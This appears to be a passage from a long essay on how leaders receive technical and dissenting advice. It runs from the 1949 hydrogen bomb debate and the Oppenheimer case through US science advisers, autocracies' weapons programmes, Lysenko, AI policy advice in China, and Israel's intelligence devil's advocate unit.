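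Secrecy and the choice of staff for the three-man committee were both partly to blame. Secrecy kept the number of people thinking about the problem very small. Truman's naval aide had suggested people of the calibre of Kennan, Oppenheimer and Conant for the staff, but the officials who did the work kept to their own departments' concerns. Oppenheimer may also have judged the middle course hopeless. He warned Kennan that any arms control plan less strict than the American proposal of 1946 would cause too much argument inside the government to be approved in time. Similarly, the adviser in Che, Dessein and Kartik's model may leave out the best option because he expects the leader to reject it.

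Bundy, who became Oppenheimer's friend, reluctantly offers another explanation. As late as 21 October 1949 Oppenheimer thought exploring the Super was unavoidable, yet less than ten days later he opposed any development. Bundy suspects that disgust at the lobbying by Strauss and the physicist Edward Teller pushed Oppenheimer into a sweeping position that was easy to defeat. If so, the problem was that the two sides had stopped looking for anything they could both accept, even though each included sincere and very able people.

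### Whether the bomb's opponents were right

The scientists' technical doubts looked justified for about a year. *Atomic Shield*, the Commission's official history by Hewlett and Duncan, describes how the Super's prospects declined at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in the first half of 1950. In August, Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950) reported that it was "still impossible to say whether or not any thermonuclear weapon is feasible". Early in 1951, Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a different design, in which radiation from an atomic bomb compresses the fusion fuel before it burns. The United States successfully tested a device of this kind on 1 November 1952.

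This was three years after Oppenheimer's committee had given the project better than even odds of success within five years. The committee's forecast was good, and the design it doubted proved unworkable. But supporters of Truman's decision can fairly reply that the intensive work he ordered exposed the old design's faults and helped lead to the new one. Oppenheimer found the new design so elegant that he dropped his technical objections.

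The hope that Stalin would follow an American example has fared much worse. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that nothing could have dissuaded the Soviet leaders from building it. He thought they would have seen an American halt as a trick or a sign of weakness and carried on. Soviet physicists had already begun serious work on the bomb in 1948. But Sakharov was a young physicist at the time and did not sit in Stalin's meetings, so he could not know how Stalin would have answered a formal proposal. He was also describing a one-sided halt, which Fermi and Rabi had not recommended.

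Herbert York, who ran the Livermore weapons laboratory in the 1950s, argued that the United States could safely have waited to develop the hydrogen bomb. He compared the two countries' tests and concluded that the Americans would have had time to catch up even if they had done nothing until the first Soviet thermonuclear test. A summary at the head of his article, *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, describes the committee's opposition as basically correct.

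Later evidence on the Soviet tests helps his case. Strauss and others stressed that the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953, only about nine months after the first American test. *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, points out that this device was a large boosted fission bomb, and that the Soviet Union did not test a design like the American one until three years after the Americans.

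The Americans took 33 months from Truman's order to their first full test. If they had started in August 1953 and worked at the same pace, they would have tested around May 1956, about six months after the Soviet Union's test of November 1955. However, the 1952 device was far too heavy for any aircraft, and the Americans needed another 16 months to test one that a bomber could carry. On that measure, they would have been nearly two years behind. But they would have had several times as many atomic bombs as the Soviet Union throughout, so Strauss's fear that the country would have been at Moscow's mercy was probably wrong.

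Bundy found York's argument convincing technically but not politically, because no president could have survived the reaction to a Soviet lead that he had chosen to allow. That seems right, and it means that although Truman had several advisers who could tell him delay was safe, he needed one who could design a delay that Congress would tolerate.

### The Oppenheimer case

In December 1953 the Commission, now chaired by Strauss, suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance. William Borden, who had helped McMahon write his letter to Truman, had told the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. One of the charges concerned Oppenheimer's opposition to the hydrogen bomb. Most of the others concerned his Communist friends and relatives, and a false story he had told security officers in 1943 about an approach on behalf of the Soviet Union.

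At the 1954 hearing, the Commission's lawyer used the 1949 report, which Oppenheimer had given as confidential advice, as evidence against his fitness to advise the government. Time's *THE OPPENHEIMER CASE* printed an exchange in which Oppenheimer testified that his committee's opposition had not been permanent, and the lawyer read out the majority's words that a super bomb "should never be produced". Rabi thought the whole proceeding was unnecessary because Oppenheimer was only a consultant. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002) quotes his testimony: "If you don't want to consult the guy, you don't consult him period."

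The hearing board voted two to one against restoring the clearance. Its chairman, Gordon Gray, did not count opposition to the bomb against Oppenheimer, but held that advisers on such matters should sincerely want "the strongest possible offensive capabilities". Bundy remarks that President Eisenhower himself would have failed this test. The Commission upheld the decision four to one, with Smyth dissenting, one day before Oppenheimer's consultancy was due to expire. The majority based its decision on his character and associations, not on his opposition to the bomb. In December 2022 Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm annulled the decision because the Commission had broken its own rules.

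Many scientists believed that the case would discourage colleagues from giving unwelcome advice. Gray's standard could have had that effect, because it made an adviser's views on policy a qualification for the job. But several of the hydrogen bomb's strongest opponents continued to advise the government. Rabi succeeded Oppenheimer as chairman of the General Advisory Committee and had ready access to Eisenhower, so opposing the bomb in 1949 did not by itself end a career. The damage is hard to measure, because anyone the case frightened into silence would have left little trace in the archives.

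Advisers who supported the bomb could lose their positions too. Arneson had favoured building it, but he told Johnson that he had to leave atomic energy work in 1954 because Strauss disliked him. He said he had offended Strauss by repeatedly bringing the State Department's position to meetings where Strauss disagreed with it. This is only Arneson's version, but it suggests that advisers could lose access over personal friction as well as over policy.

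### Scientists inside the White House

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, Eisenhower moved a little-used panel of scientists from the defence mobilisation office into the White House. It became the President's Science Advisory Committee, with fewer than twenty part-time members, mostly from universities. James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, chaired it and met Eisenhower regularly as his science adviser.

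The new committee soon affected policy on nuclear tests. Until then Eisenhower had relied heavily on Strauss, Teller and Ernest Lawrence, who wanted testing to continue. When Rabi told him in October 1957 that halting tests would preserve an American lead, Strauss disagreed, and Eisenhower recorded in his diary how bitterly the two groups of scientists disliked each other. In the spring of 1958 Killian's committee advised him that a test ban would benefit the country. Nikita Khrushchev had meanwhile announced a halt to Soviet tests, and the American government joined it five months later, as *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control PART3* (2019) recounts.

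Eisenhower already wanted to slow the arms race, and the committee gave him expert support for a policy that his previous experts had told him was unsafe. The committee's side also made a serious mistake. Western and Soviet scientists agreed at Geneva in the summer of 1958 on a system for detecting underground tests, but data from American explosions that autumn showed that small tests were harder to tell from earthquakes than the scientists had thought. Teller's allies had warned about this kind of problem. The treaty of 1963 banned tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground.

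Missile defence soured the committee's relations with presidents. In January 1967 Lyndon Johnson asked the current and former presidential science advisers and Pentagon research directors whether a defence against a Soviet missile attack would work. According to York, who was there, they all said no. Johnson still approved a smaller system that September, officially to protect against China, while Republicans were accusing him of leaving the country undefended.

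Some of the scientists argued in public after their private advice failed. Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, who had both served on the committee, published an article in *Scientific American* in March 1968 explaining how an attacker could defeat the planned system. In space, there is no air to slow light objects, so a cheap balloon travels exactly like a warhead and the defenders would have to shoot at everything. The attacker could also explode a warhead high up to blind the defenders' radar.

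Richard Nixon redesigned the system in 1969, mainly to protect American missile silos. Killian and other former presidential science advisers criticised it before Congress. When senators asked David Packard, the deputy defence secretary, which outside scientists he had consulted, he named the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky. Panofsky then testified that they had met by chance at an airport. The Senate split 50–50 on the system that August, and the vice president broke the tie in its favour. The army's only site became fully operational in October 1975, and Congress voted almost immediately to close it.

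In 1969 the White House science office asked Garwin to lead a review of the supersonic transport, a government-funded airliner meant to fly faster than sound. His panel recommended that the government stop paying for the prototypes. The White House kept the report confidential, and Nixon decided to continue. In 1970 Garwin, who was again a member of the president's committee, testified to Congress against the aircraft, relying on public information about its noise and cost. Congress ended the funding in March 1971, and the report came out that summer after a lawsuit.

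### The complaint about disloyalty

Nixon's staff regarded this as betrayal, because the president had taken advice and made a lawful decision, and one of his own advisers had then helped Congress overturn it. Garwin did not reveal the report, but congressmen listened to him partly because he advised the president. If advisers can do this, a careful president will ask them fewer questions and share fewer doubts with them, and future presidents will lose out too. A general who resigns before criticising a policy, as Mattis did, avoids most of that harm, and Garwin could have done the same.

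Nixon's first science adviser, Lee DuBridge, had earlier taken a more discreet approach. He was one of the six scientists who had signed the majority opinion against the hydrogen bomb. DuBridge advised against the supersonic transport within the government, then defended the president's decision in public. This kept him loyal in Malis's sense, but it also meant that Congress, which had to vote on the money, heard him support a project he had privately opposed.

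Garwin argued in his defence that he was a part-time consultant with obligations to the public as well as to the president, and that committee members had never promised to keep quiet about matters already in the open. This argument is reasonable when Congress is about to spend large sums and the government is withholding an unfavourable review. It is weaker for secret military questions, where an adviser can't easily separate what he learned in the White House from what he could have read in a newspaper. The trouble arose partly because nobody had settled the terms of the job in advance.

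After his re-election Nixon accepted the committee members' resignations and did not replace them. In January 1973 he announced that he was also abolishing the White House science office, and he gave the science adviser's duties to the director of the National Science Foundation. His official reason was to shrink the president's staff. Scientists' public opposition over the Vietnam War, missile defence and the aircraft probably mattered more, although it is hard to tell which dispute was decisive. Congress restored the office in 1976, but presidents had no comparable committee until George H. W. Bush created the present science council in 1990.

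### Reagan's speech on missile defence

On 23 March 1983 Ronald Reagan announced a research programme to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The Joint Chiefs of Staff had told him on 11 February that missile defence deserved another look, but they had not proposed anything so ambitious. A few National Security Council staff then prepared the announcement in secret. George Keyworth, the science adviser, and George Shultz, the Secretary of State, learned of it only days beforehand. Shultz objected and obtained some changes to the text.

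Keyworth's advisory council had recently reviewed military technology, including missile defence, and had found no breakthrough to justify a change of policy. Nobody asked the council about the speech. Keyworth had doubts, but he helped write it and became one of the programme's main defenders. John Bardeen, who had won two Nobel Prizes in physics, resigned from the council in protest.

The technical review came later, from outside the government. In 1987 a panel of the American Physical Society reported that even under the best conditions, scientists would need at least another decade of intensive research to judge whether laser and particle-beam weapons could defend against missiles. The United States spent roughly $30 billion over ten years without building the shield Reagan had described.

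In his defence, Reagan's supporters can fairly point out that he asked for research, not deployment, and warned in the speech that success might not come before the end of the century. He also thought the experts were too comfortable with a strategy of threatening to kill millions of people, so a conventional review might have ended a worthwhile idea. Some supporters credit the programme with pushing Soviet leaders towards arms reductions, though historians disagree about how much it contributed. Even if those supporters are right, Reagan would have learned from a review which parts of his promise he could not keep. Officials could have carried one out confidentially in a few weeks, and there was no need to give the speech in March.

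Reagan compares poorly with Truman. Truman's final meeting lasted only seven minutes, but he had received written arguments from both sides weeks earlier, including the best technical case against what he was about to do. Reagan had nothing similar when he announced his programme.

### How far the papers can be trusted

Documents written at the time are the best check on participants' later memories. Acheson's memoirs describe a meeting in December 1950 at which the British ambassador, Oliver Franks, knelt beside Truman's desk and drafted two sentences about the use of atomic bombs. Arneson told Johnson that Franks was not in the room and that Arneson himself wrote both sentences. He said minutes from the time support his account, but one of the memoranda he relied on has the wrong year. According to a scholar writing Franks's biography, Franks himself had come to believe Acheson's story.

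The best-known records can also mislead. Galison and Bernstein argue that historians relied too much on the transcript of Oppenheimer's hearing, in which lawyers divided everyone into people for and against the hydrogen bomb. Papers from before 1949 show the same scientists hesitating and changing sides. For decades historians also had only the American side of the story. David Holloway, who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb*, told the Nuclear Museum that he could interview participants and visit the main weapons laboratory only after the Soviet Union opened up in the late 1980s.

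Historians can learn much less from archives about what would have happened if the decisions had been different. York could estimate what would have been lost by waiting because both countries ran tests and the dates are known. The missed chance Bundy describes depends on how Stalin would have responded to a proposed test ban in 1950, but no American official proposed one to him, so there is no reply for historians to find.

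## Loyalty and technical advice in autocracies

Scientists who gave an American president unwelcome advice might be ignored or, at worst, lose a clearance or a post, but Stalin could have his scientists shot. If loyalty and fear make advice worse, the damage should be easiest to see in a personalist regime, a government in which one ruler controls appointments and no other body can restrain or remove that ruler.

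### Which autocracies start wars and lose them

The political scientist Jessica Weeks compared such regimes with other autocracies in *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012) and the book *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014). She classified autocracies by whether other members of the elite could punish the leader and whether the leaders were civilians or soldiers. She calls a regime a machine if civilian leaders answer to a civilian elite, and a junta if officers answer to other officers. An unconstrained ruler is a boss if he is a civilian and a strongman if he is a soldier.

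Weeks sorted the regimes by building on an existing dataset and using a long list of questions, such as whether the leader controlled political appointments or had created security forces loyal to himself. Her categories therefore measure a ruler's control over his subordinates, not what they told him.

Bosses and strongmen started military disputes significantly more often than democracies did, while machines were no more aggressive than democracies. According to Michael McKoy's 2015 review of the book, strongmen lost 73 per cent of their wars between 1921 and 2007 and bosses lost 56 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for democracies and 25 per cent for machines. Autocrats who answer to colleagues did about as well as elected leaders, so autocracy alone doesn't seem to be the problem.

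Fear among subordinates is only one of the reasons Weeks offers. Frightened aides tell the ruler what he wants to hear, so he overrates his chances of winning a war. But a ruler whom nobody can remove also risks little from a failed war, and the kind of person who fights his way to absolute power may like using force. Reiter, Downes and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 7*, discuss how far her evidence can separate these causes. Hein Goemans, one of the reviewers, argues that it can't, because the causes occur together in the same regimes.

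Personalist rulers may also lose wars because their armies are bad. Alexander Downes describes how rulers who fear a coup replace competent officers with loyal ones, forbid neighbouring units to talk to each other and allow little realistic training. Choosing officers for loyalty would therefore do harm on the battlefield even if the ruler's advisers were frank. McKoy adds that Saddam Hussein may have invaded Kuwait in 1990 because falling oil revenue threatened his hold on power. If he was gambling to keep power, he might have invaded even with excellent advice.

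Some of the numbers also rest on few cases. Juntas lost three of their eight wars, and Japan fought four of the eight. Alex Weisiger points out that Japan could reasonably count as the loser in two wars that Weeks scored as draws, which would raise the juntas' losses to five of eight, about the same rate as for personalist regimes. Her four types also leave out almost 59 per cent of the years that countries spent under autocracy between 1945 and 2000, mostly because the regimes were new, unstable or monarchies.

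Even under a collective leadership, where a large elite is able to punish the leader, a very small circle can make a particular decision. Weeks classes Leonid Brezhnev's government as this kind of regime, which she calls a machine. Yet a handful of Politburo members decided among themselves to invade Afghanistan in 1979, although the chief of the general staff objected. The invasion began the longest foreign war in Soviet history.

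A small circle also appears to have made Russia's decision to invade Ukraine in February 2022. Two weeks into the war, Koning (2022) wrote in *Why Putin is Losing* that Vladimir Putin fitted Weeks's description of a boss. The political scientist Erica Frantz told the Niskanen Center that such rulers have often purged anyone who might tell them the truth. These are outsiders' interpretations. The best direct evidence is a televised meeting three days before the invasion, at which Putin bullied his foreign intelligence chief for answering hesitantly. The Financial Times, citing unnamed people close to the Kremlin, reported that Putin's foreign minister learned of the invasion only hours beforehand. Nobody outside has seen the intelligence Putin received, so it is unclear whether his aides misled him or he ignored them. American officials also expected Kyiv to fall within days, so an honest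 adviser could have made the same mistake.

### Rulers and their bomb-makers

Weapons programmes reveal more about technical advice than wars do. Seven countries began nuclear weapons projects between the 1940s and the 1960s, and all seven succeeded, after seven years on average. Of the ten that tried from 1970 onwards, only three had succeeded by the time *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013) discussed the record. Those three took 17 years on average. The later projects' poorer record is odd, because the technology was older and much better known by then.

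In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), Hymans blames rulers for the slowdown in nuclear weapons projects. A bomb project needs thousands of skilled people to solve problems that their rulers don't understand. These people work well when they control their own methods and take professional pride in the result. In states with strong institutions, officials mostly let them work without interference. In what Hymans calls neo-patrimonial states, where power is personal and rulers can bend the rules, leaders meddle and scientists lose motivation, which threats and bonuses can't replace. Hymans told The Diplomat (2012) that export controls and inspections had some effect in recent years, but that the main cause of the slowdown lay inside the states.

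His critics accept that management matters but doubt that meddling explains the failures. Gaurav Kampani notes that Saddam Hussein largely left his nuclear scientists alone from 1981 to 1987, yet they made little progress. Their chief, Jafar Dhia Jafar, insisted on his own approach to enriching uranium over a proven one and kept his teams from sharing information. Saddam's son-in-law took over and began interfering only in 1987, when the project was already far behind what it had promised. The same regime also produced missiles and chemical weapons. Kampani's objection is a good one, and it exposes a gap in the usual advice to leave experts alone, because Jafar's scientists could not argue with him even when politicians stayed out of their work.

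Matthew Fuhrmann objects that nuclear programs sometimes succeed under personal rule. By Hymans's own measures, the Soviet Union was a neo-patrimonial state, yet it ran the second most efficient bomb project in history. Mao Zedong's China also succeeded quickly. Hymans replies that leaders in both countries respected their nuclear scientists' autonomy. That preserves his claim about how to manage scientists but weakens his claim that the type of state determines how rulers treat them.

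Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Unclear Physics* (2016) compares the nuclear weapons programmes of Saddam Hussein's Iraq and Muammar Gaddafi's Libya, using archives, fieldwork and interviews with scientists and decision-makers (Wilson Center, *Unclear Physics*). In The Page 99 Test (2016), she gives an example of fear keeping bad technical news from a leader. The scientific head of the Iraqi programme had promised Saddam a major breakthrough. Two years later, he told his senior colleagues that they would miss the deadline, and one of them asked whether Saddam would hear of it. They argued for hours, in what participants remembered as the most stressful meeting of the programme, and did not tell him.

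Unlike Hymans, Braut-Hegghammer argues that the ruler's problem is that he can't see what his scientists are doing. Personalist leaders weaken the state so that nobody in it can challenge them, and then lack officials who could check a scientist's claims. According to CISAC's *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons*, Saddam fragmented the Iraqi state, and Gaddafi did even more damage by dismantling Libya's institutions. Hymans's account implies that such a ruler should interfere less, while Braut-Hegghammer's implies that he also needs someone who understands the work and doesn't depend on the people doing it.

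The two accounts even differ on how close Iraq came to building a bomb. Hymans concludes that Saddam never came close before 1991, but according to the Wilson Center's summary of Braut-Hegghammer's work, Iraq was close to success and Libya was nowhere near it.

Juan Perón's Argentina shows how an independent check can help a leader who has trusted a single expert. In March 1951 Perón announced that Ronald Richter, an émigré physicist working on a lake island, had achieved controlled nuclear fusion. Nobody else had been able to test Richter's claims. The following year Perón sent a group of Argentine scientists to inspect the laboratory. They found no fusion, and the government shut the project down.

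### Geneticists and physicists under Stalin

Stalin's Soviet Union allows a comparison between two sciences under the same ruler. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist, rejected the gene and taught that plants pass on changes they acquire from their surroundings. He promised better crops within a few years, while geneticists said breeding would take longer. The most eminent geneticist, Nikolai Vavilov, died in prison in 1943.

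Even so, Stalin did hear the case against Lysenko. In April 1948 Yuri Zhdanov, who ran the party's science department and was the son of one of Stalin's closest colleagues, criticised Lysenko in a lecture to party officials. Lysenko complained to Stalin, who backed him and edited the speech Lysenko gave to the agricultural academy that summer. Stalin wrote a mocking question about mathematics beside the draft's claim that every science serves a social class. On the last day of the meeting, Lysenko announced that the party's Central Committee had approved his speech. *Pravda* printed Zhdanov's apology the same morning, several biologists recanted at the meeting, and universities stopped teaching genetics.

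Zhdanov had about as much access to Stalin as a dissenter could have, but it made no difference. Stalin had believed since his youth that organisms inherit acquired traits. He was sharp enough to laugh at some of Lysenko's nonsense, but he imposed the rest on the country.

The physicists fared better. Some philosophers and university physicists wanted a similar meeting in March 1949 to denounce relativity and quantum mechanics as bourgeois idealism, but the authorities cancelled it. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* repeats a story about why. Lavrenti Beria, the former secret police chief who oversaw the bomb project, asked its scientific head, Igor Kurchatov, whether physicists could do without the two theories. Kurchatov replied that they would then have to do without the bomb. Stalin supposedly told Beria to leave the physicists in peace, because "we can always shoot them later".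 The story rests on later recollection, and quarrels among the physicists themselves may also have contributed to the cancellation.

This protection covered little beyond arguments about physics. Pyotr Kapitsa, one of the country's best-known physicists, sat on the committee Beria chaired. In October and November 1945 he wrote to Stalin to complain about Beria's contempt for scientists. He compared Beria to a conductor who waves the baton but can't read the score, and asked Stalin to show Beria the letter. He also wanted Soviet scientists to look for a cheaper route to the bomb instead of copying the Americans.

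Stalin let Kapitsa leave the committee that December. The following August Kapitsa lost the institute he had founded, and for years he did experiments in a laboratory at his country house. He stayed out of prison, reportedly because Stalin had told Beria that Beria could dismiss Kapitsa but not touch him. Kapitsa got the institute back in 1955, after Stalin and Beria were dead.

The project copied the American design that Soviet spies had obtained, largely because everyone knew it worked, and tested it successfully in August 1949. Two years later the physicists tested their own design, which weighed about half as much and was roughly twice as powerful, so Kapitsa had good reason for his faith in Soviet scientists. But Stalin wanted a bomb as soon as possible, and copying was probably the better way to get one quickly. In this case the leadership removed an able and sincere dissenter, and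 the project still succeeded within four years.

A popular explanation for the contrast is that a bomb test clearly succeeds or fails, so Beria could not be fooled for long. He could also check his physicists' work against stolen American data before the test. Lysenko's supporters collected their own results from farms and could blame a bad harvest on the weather. When one of Lysenko's methods disappointed, he had another ready.

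This explanation is incomplete, because harvests also tested Lysenko's advice every year. His promises failed in many seasons, yet he kept much of his power until Nikita Khrushchev fell in 1964. American farmers had meanwhile raised their yields with hybrid maize, which geneticists had developed, so Stalin and Khrushchev could see that the rival theory worked abroad, much as they could see that the American bomb worked. Iraq doesn't fit the explanation well either. Saddam's scientists were also building something that would either explode or not, but that test was years away, and until then they could hide each missed deadline.

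A quick test seems to protect honest advice only when the ruler badly wants the result and the people being tested don't control what he hears about it. Stalin badly wanted a bomb, and the scientists building it didn't control what he heard about the test. His need for grain was just as real, but he let Lysenko evaluate the results of his own work.

### AI advice to China's leaders

Chinese leaders face the same difficulty with AI, where a failed product is obvious but a danger may stay hidden. Weeks generally classes China after 1976 as a machine. Her data end before Xi Jinping took power in 2012, and he has since abolished the presidential term limit and filled the top posts with allies. If China has become more personalist, her findings suggest that its leaders now get worse advice, but we can't tell from them whether this has happened with AI.

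The most visible channel for advice is the Politburo study session, at which an expert lectures to the party's two dozen or so top leaders and Xi then speaks. The computer scientist Gao Wen lectured on AI in October 2018, and Zheng Nanning, an AI researcher at Xi'an Jiaotong University, in April 2025. The state news agency Xinhua reported that members discussed Zheng's lecture, but not what he told them or what they asked. According to its summary of Xi's remarks, he said that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning and respond to emergencies. Officials prepare these sessions in advance, so they may present a policy that the leaders have already chosen.

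Experts have a formal role at lower levels. In 2019 China's science ministry created a committee on AI governance under Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua University. The committee published principles that year and ethical norms in 2021. The clearest evidence that outside objections can change policy comes from the internet regulator's rules on generative AI. In April 2023 the regulator proposed requiring all generative AI output to be true and accurate. Companies and scholars objected that no developer could guarantee this, and the final rules in July required only effective measures to improve accuracy. The final rules kept the requirement that content uphold "core socialist values".

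Several prominent scientists also speak openly about catastrophic risk. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, signed a 2024 article in *Science* with Xue, former Baidu president Zhang Ya-Qin, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, warning that people could lose control of advanced AI. Xi wrote Yao a warm public letter that June about Yao's teaching and research. The letter is evidence of Yao's standing, but not of Xi's views on losing control of AI.

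These warnings resemble the government's own statements, so they aren't really dissent. In July 2024 the Central Committee called for a system to oversee AI safety, and in September 2025 a government-backed standards body included loss of control in its revised framework of AI risks. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to stronger monitoring of AI risks. The scientists may have influenced these policies, or the party may allow them to speak because they agree with it. A better test would be whether a senior scientist could publicly oppose the army's use of AI, or the drive to replace American chips, and keep his position, but no such case is well known.

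China's response to Nvidia's H20 chip shows how little outsiders can learn about a contested decision. In July 2025 the United States allowed Nvidia to resume selling the chip to China. Chinese AI developers wanted it, while Chinese chipmakers stood to gain if developers couldn't buy it. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws, and officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip. The Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that remarks by the American commerce secretary had offended some senior leaders. No public document shows whether anyone put the developers' case to Xi or, if there was an argument, who won it.

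The Chinese Communist Party does not publish minutes of Politburo meetings or the confidential reports that officials and scholars send to its leaders. It has said very little about the Central Science and Technology Commission, created in 2023 to direct science policy, and has published no full list of the commission's members. Historians could read Stalin's notes on Lysenko's speech only after the Soviet archives opened, more than forty years later.

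## Official inquiries and the dissent offices they produced

Democracies usually open their files much sooner than the Soviet Union did, especially after a disaster. An official inquiry may be reading secret papers and questioning ministers under oath within months of a failed war or a lethal epidemic. Several inquiries have partly blamed a lack of dissent among a leader's advisers, and governments have responded by creating offices whose job is to disagree. Some of these offices have existed long enough to have faced a real test.

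### Israel's devil's advocates

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, the Jewish holiday of Yom Kippur. The Israeli cabinet soon appointed a commission under Chief Justice Shimon Agranat, which heard 58 witnesses in 140 sessions, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission*.

In its interim report, the Agranat Commission (1974) traced the surprise to what officers called "the conception". Military intelligence believed that Egypt would not attack until it could bomb Israel's airfields, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Analysts had many reports of an unprecedented build-up on both fronts, but they took it for an exercise in Egypt and a defensive deployment in Syria. On 5 October they still rated the probability of war as low. The director of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, had also promised the army enough notice to call up its reserves, so the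 army had no detailed plan for holding off a surprise attack without them. Zeira gave a warning at about 4.30 on the morning of the attack, but he expected the attack four hours later than it came.

On 1 and 3 October, a lieutenant in the army's southern command gave his superior documents on Egypt's war preparations. Another officer was reprimanded for warning that Syria would attack (Keinon, *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning*). Only military intelligence assessed intelligence for the government, so ministers had no rival assessment to compare with Zeira's.

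The commission recommended dismissing Zeira and the army's chief of staff, David Elazar. It cleared the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, reasoning that he had no duty to take precautions beyond those his military advisers recommended. This standard is troubling because a minister who is safe if he follows official advice has little reason to seek a second opinion. The commission also praised Prime Minister Golda Meir for ordering a full mobilisation on the morning of the war. She had just heard two advisers disagree, with Elazar wanting to call up many more reservists than Dayan did.

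To end the monopoly on assessment, the commission proposed an intelligence adviser for the prime minister, more research in the foreign ministry and an analysis unit in Mossad, the foreign intelligence service. *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?* (Roll, 2025) reports that most of these changes did not last. Military intelligence resisted losing its leading role, and senior ministers did not want the prime minister to gain more power over intelligence. *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (Kuperwasser, 2007) reports that prime ministers also disliked the idea of an adviser, fearing that a go-between would disrupt their close relations with the agencies.

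A small review department inside military intelligence did survive. Officers call it Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase for an argument that the opposite is true. Kuperwasser, who ran the directorate's research division until 2006, writes that the department's experienced officers regularly wrote papers against the division's assessments and explored disasters nobody expected. Their memos went straight to the director and all the main decision-makers. Any analyst could also write a "different opinion" memo without criticism from senior officers, but few did. Kuperwasser says this was because the official assessments already included their views. Analysts may also have been less sure than he was that dissent was safe.

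In the three weeks before Hamas attacked from Gaza on 7 October 2023, the department's head warned four times that the group would soon start a confrontation, according to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, which relays an Israeli television report. He sent notes to senior military and political decision-makers on 21 and 26 September and made the same case at two intelligence meetings. The prevailing view was that Hamas wanted quiet, but he argued that it would act because Israel was moving towards normal relations with Saudi Arabia and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering. The army and the government did not act on the warnings, and Hamas-led militants killed nearly 1,200 people.

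This account comes from a letter the officer wrote that December, when he had a strong reason to make his warnings look clear. But he gave dates and said the notes had gone out widely, so others could check his claims. By his own summary, the warning included a motive and a rough time for an attack, but no method or place.

Former insiders and other critics mostly blame the department's weakness. The Cipher Brief reports that it had shrunk to a handful of staff. A former deputy foreign minister, writing in The Jerusalem Post, points out that the department answered to the director whose work it criticised. He adds that its officers relied mainly on summaries by the analysts they were supposed to challenge, so they could question the conclusions but would often have missed a raw report that contradicted them. INSS's *Intelligence Supervision* reviews a book by three Israeli intelligence specialists,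 which found that the department was more effective when the director trusted its head.

A stronger department would still have had the problem that its job is to disagree. If it sends one warning of war a month, and an attack follows only one of them in 20 years, then 239 of 240 warnings are false alarms. A leader who called up the reserves each time would ruin the economy, but ignoring every warning would also be a mistake. If moving extra troops to the border for a month costs one unit and would prevent a loss of 1,000 units if an attack came, the expected benefit is about four times the cost. The sensible response to such a warning is often a cheap precaution or a search for more evidence, and a department that can only write memos can't order either.

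The belief that Hamas did not want war was also much more widespread than the error of 1973. The historian Uri Bar-Joseph told Milshtein (2026), for *50 years and one day*, that many people in military intelligence had given warnings in 1973 and Zeira had ignored them, whereas in 2023 most of the directorate was wrong. By then Israel had more than one agency assessing Gaza, as Agranat had wanted, but Roll notes that they shared a mistaken view of Hamas. The political leadership also held this view, and its Palestinian strategy depended on it. Because the agencies shared the same assumption, having several of them gave the government little more protection than having one.

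Again, there were dissenters in the lower ranks. A sergeant in the army's electronic intelligence unit warned senior officers that Hamas's attack plan was no longer only on paper, and a lieutenant colonel replied that it sounded "imaginary", according to IDA, an American defence research institute. Unlike the devil's advocate, the sergeant was an authentic dissenter with specific evidence, but she had no more success.

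The army published summaries of its own investigations in February 2025. They describe a "fundamental misunderstanding" of Hamas that went back many years, as NPR reported in *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025). An army official told JNS that there had been "no systematic or significant effort" to challenge the strategy. This seems to conflict with the existence of a department whose job was to challenge it, unless the army thought the department's work too slight to count. After reviewing 25 inquiries and interviewing 80 officials, a panel led by the retired general Sami Turgeman concluded in November 2025 that the army had enough intelligence to have raised the alarm, JNS reported.

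These military inquiries are weaker evidence than Agranat's. Some investigators had served for years with the commanders they were investigating, according to Israel Hayom (2025). Ynetnews reports in *Between accountability and absurdity* that the Turgeman panel published little and gave its conclusions about responsibility orally. Three years after the attack, Israel still had no state commission on it. Helm (2026) writes in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* that critics of the government fear evidence will disappear and memories will fade. Until such a commission sits, nobody can say who read the two September notes or why they rejected them. The army has meanwhile enlarged the devil's advocate department.

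### Iraq's weapons

In Israel, the dissenters struggled to be heard. American dissenters' objections on Iraq made little difference, even though the government printed them in its most authoritative intelligence document.

In October 2002, shortly before Congress voted on war, the intelligence agencies gave it an estimate of Iraq's weapons. Most agencies judged that Saddam Hussein was rebuilding his nuclear programme, and cited his attempts to buy strong aluminium tubes, which could be used in centrifuges for enriching uranium. The Energy Department, which had the government's best centrifuge experts, doubted that the tubes were for centrifuges. The State Department's intelligence bureau thought they were probably for artillery rockets. It gave its reasons in a separate box and said it had not seen a compelling case that the programme had restarted. After the invasion, American inspectors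 found no active nuclear programme and concluded that the tubes had been for rockets.

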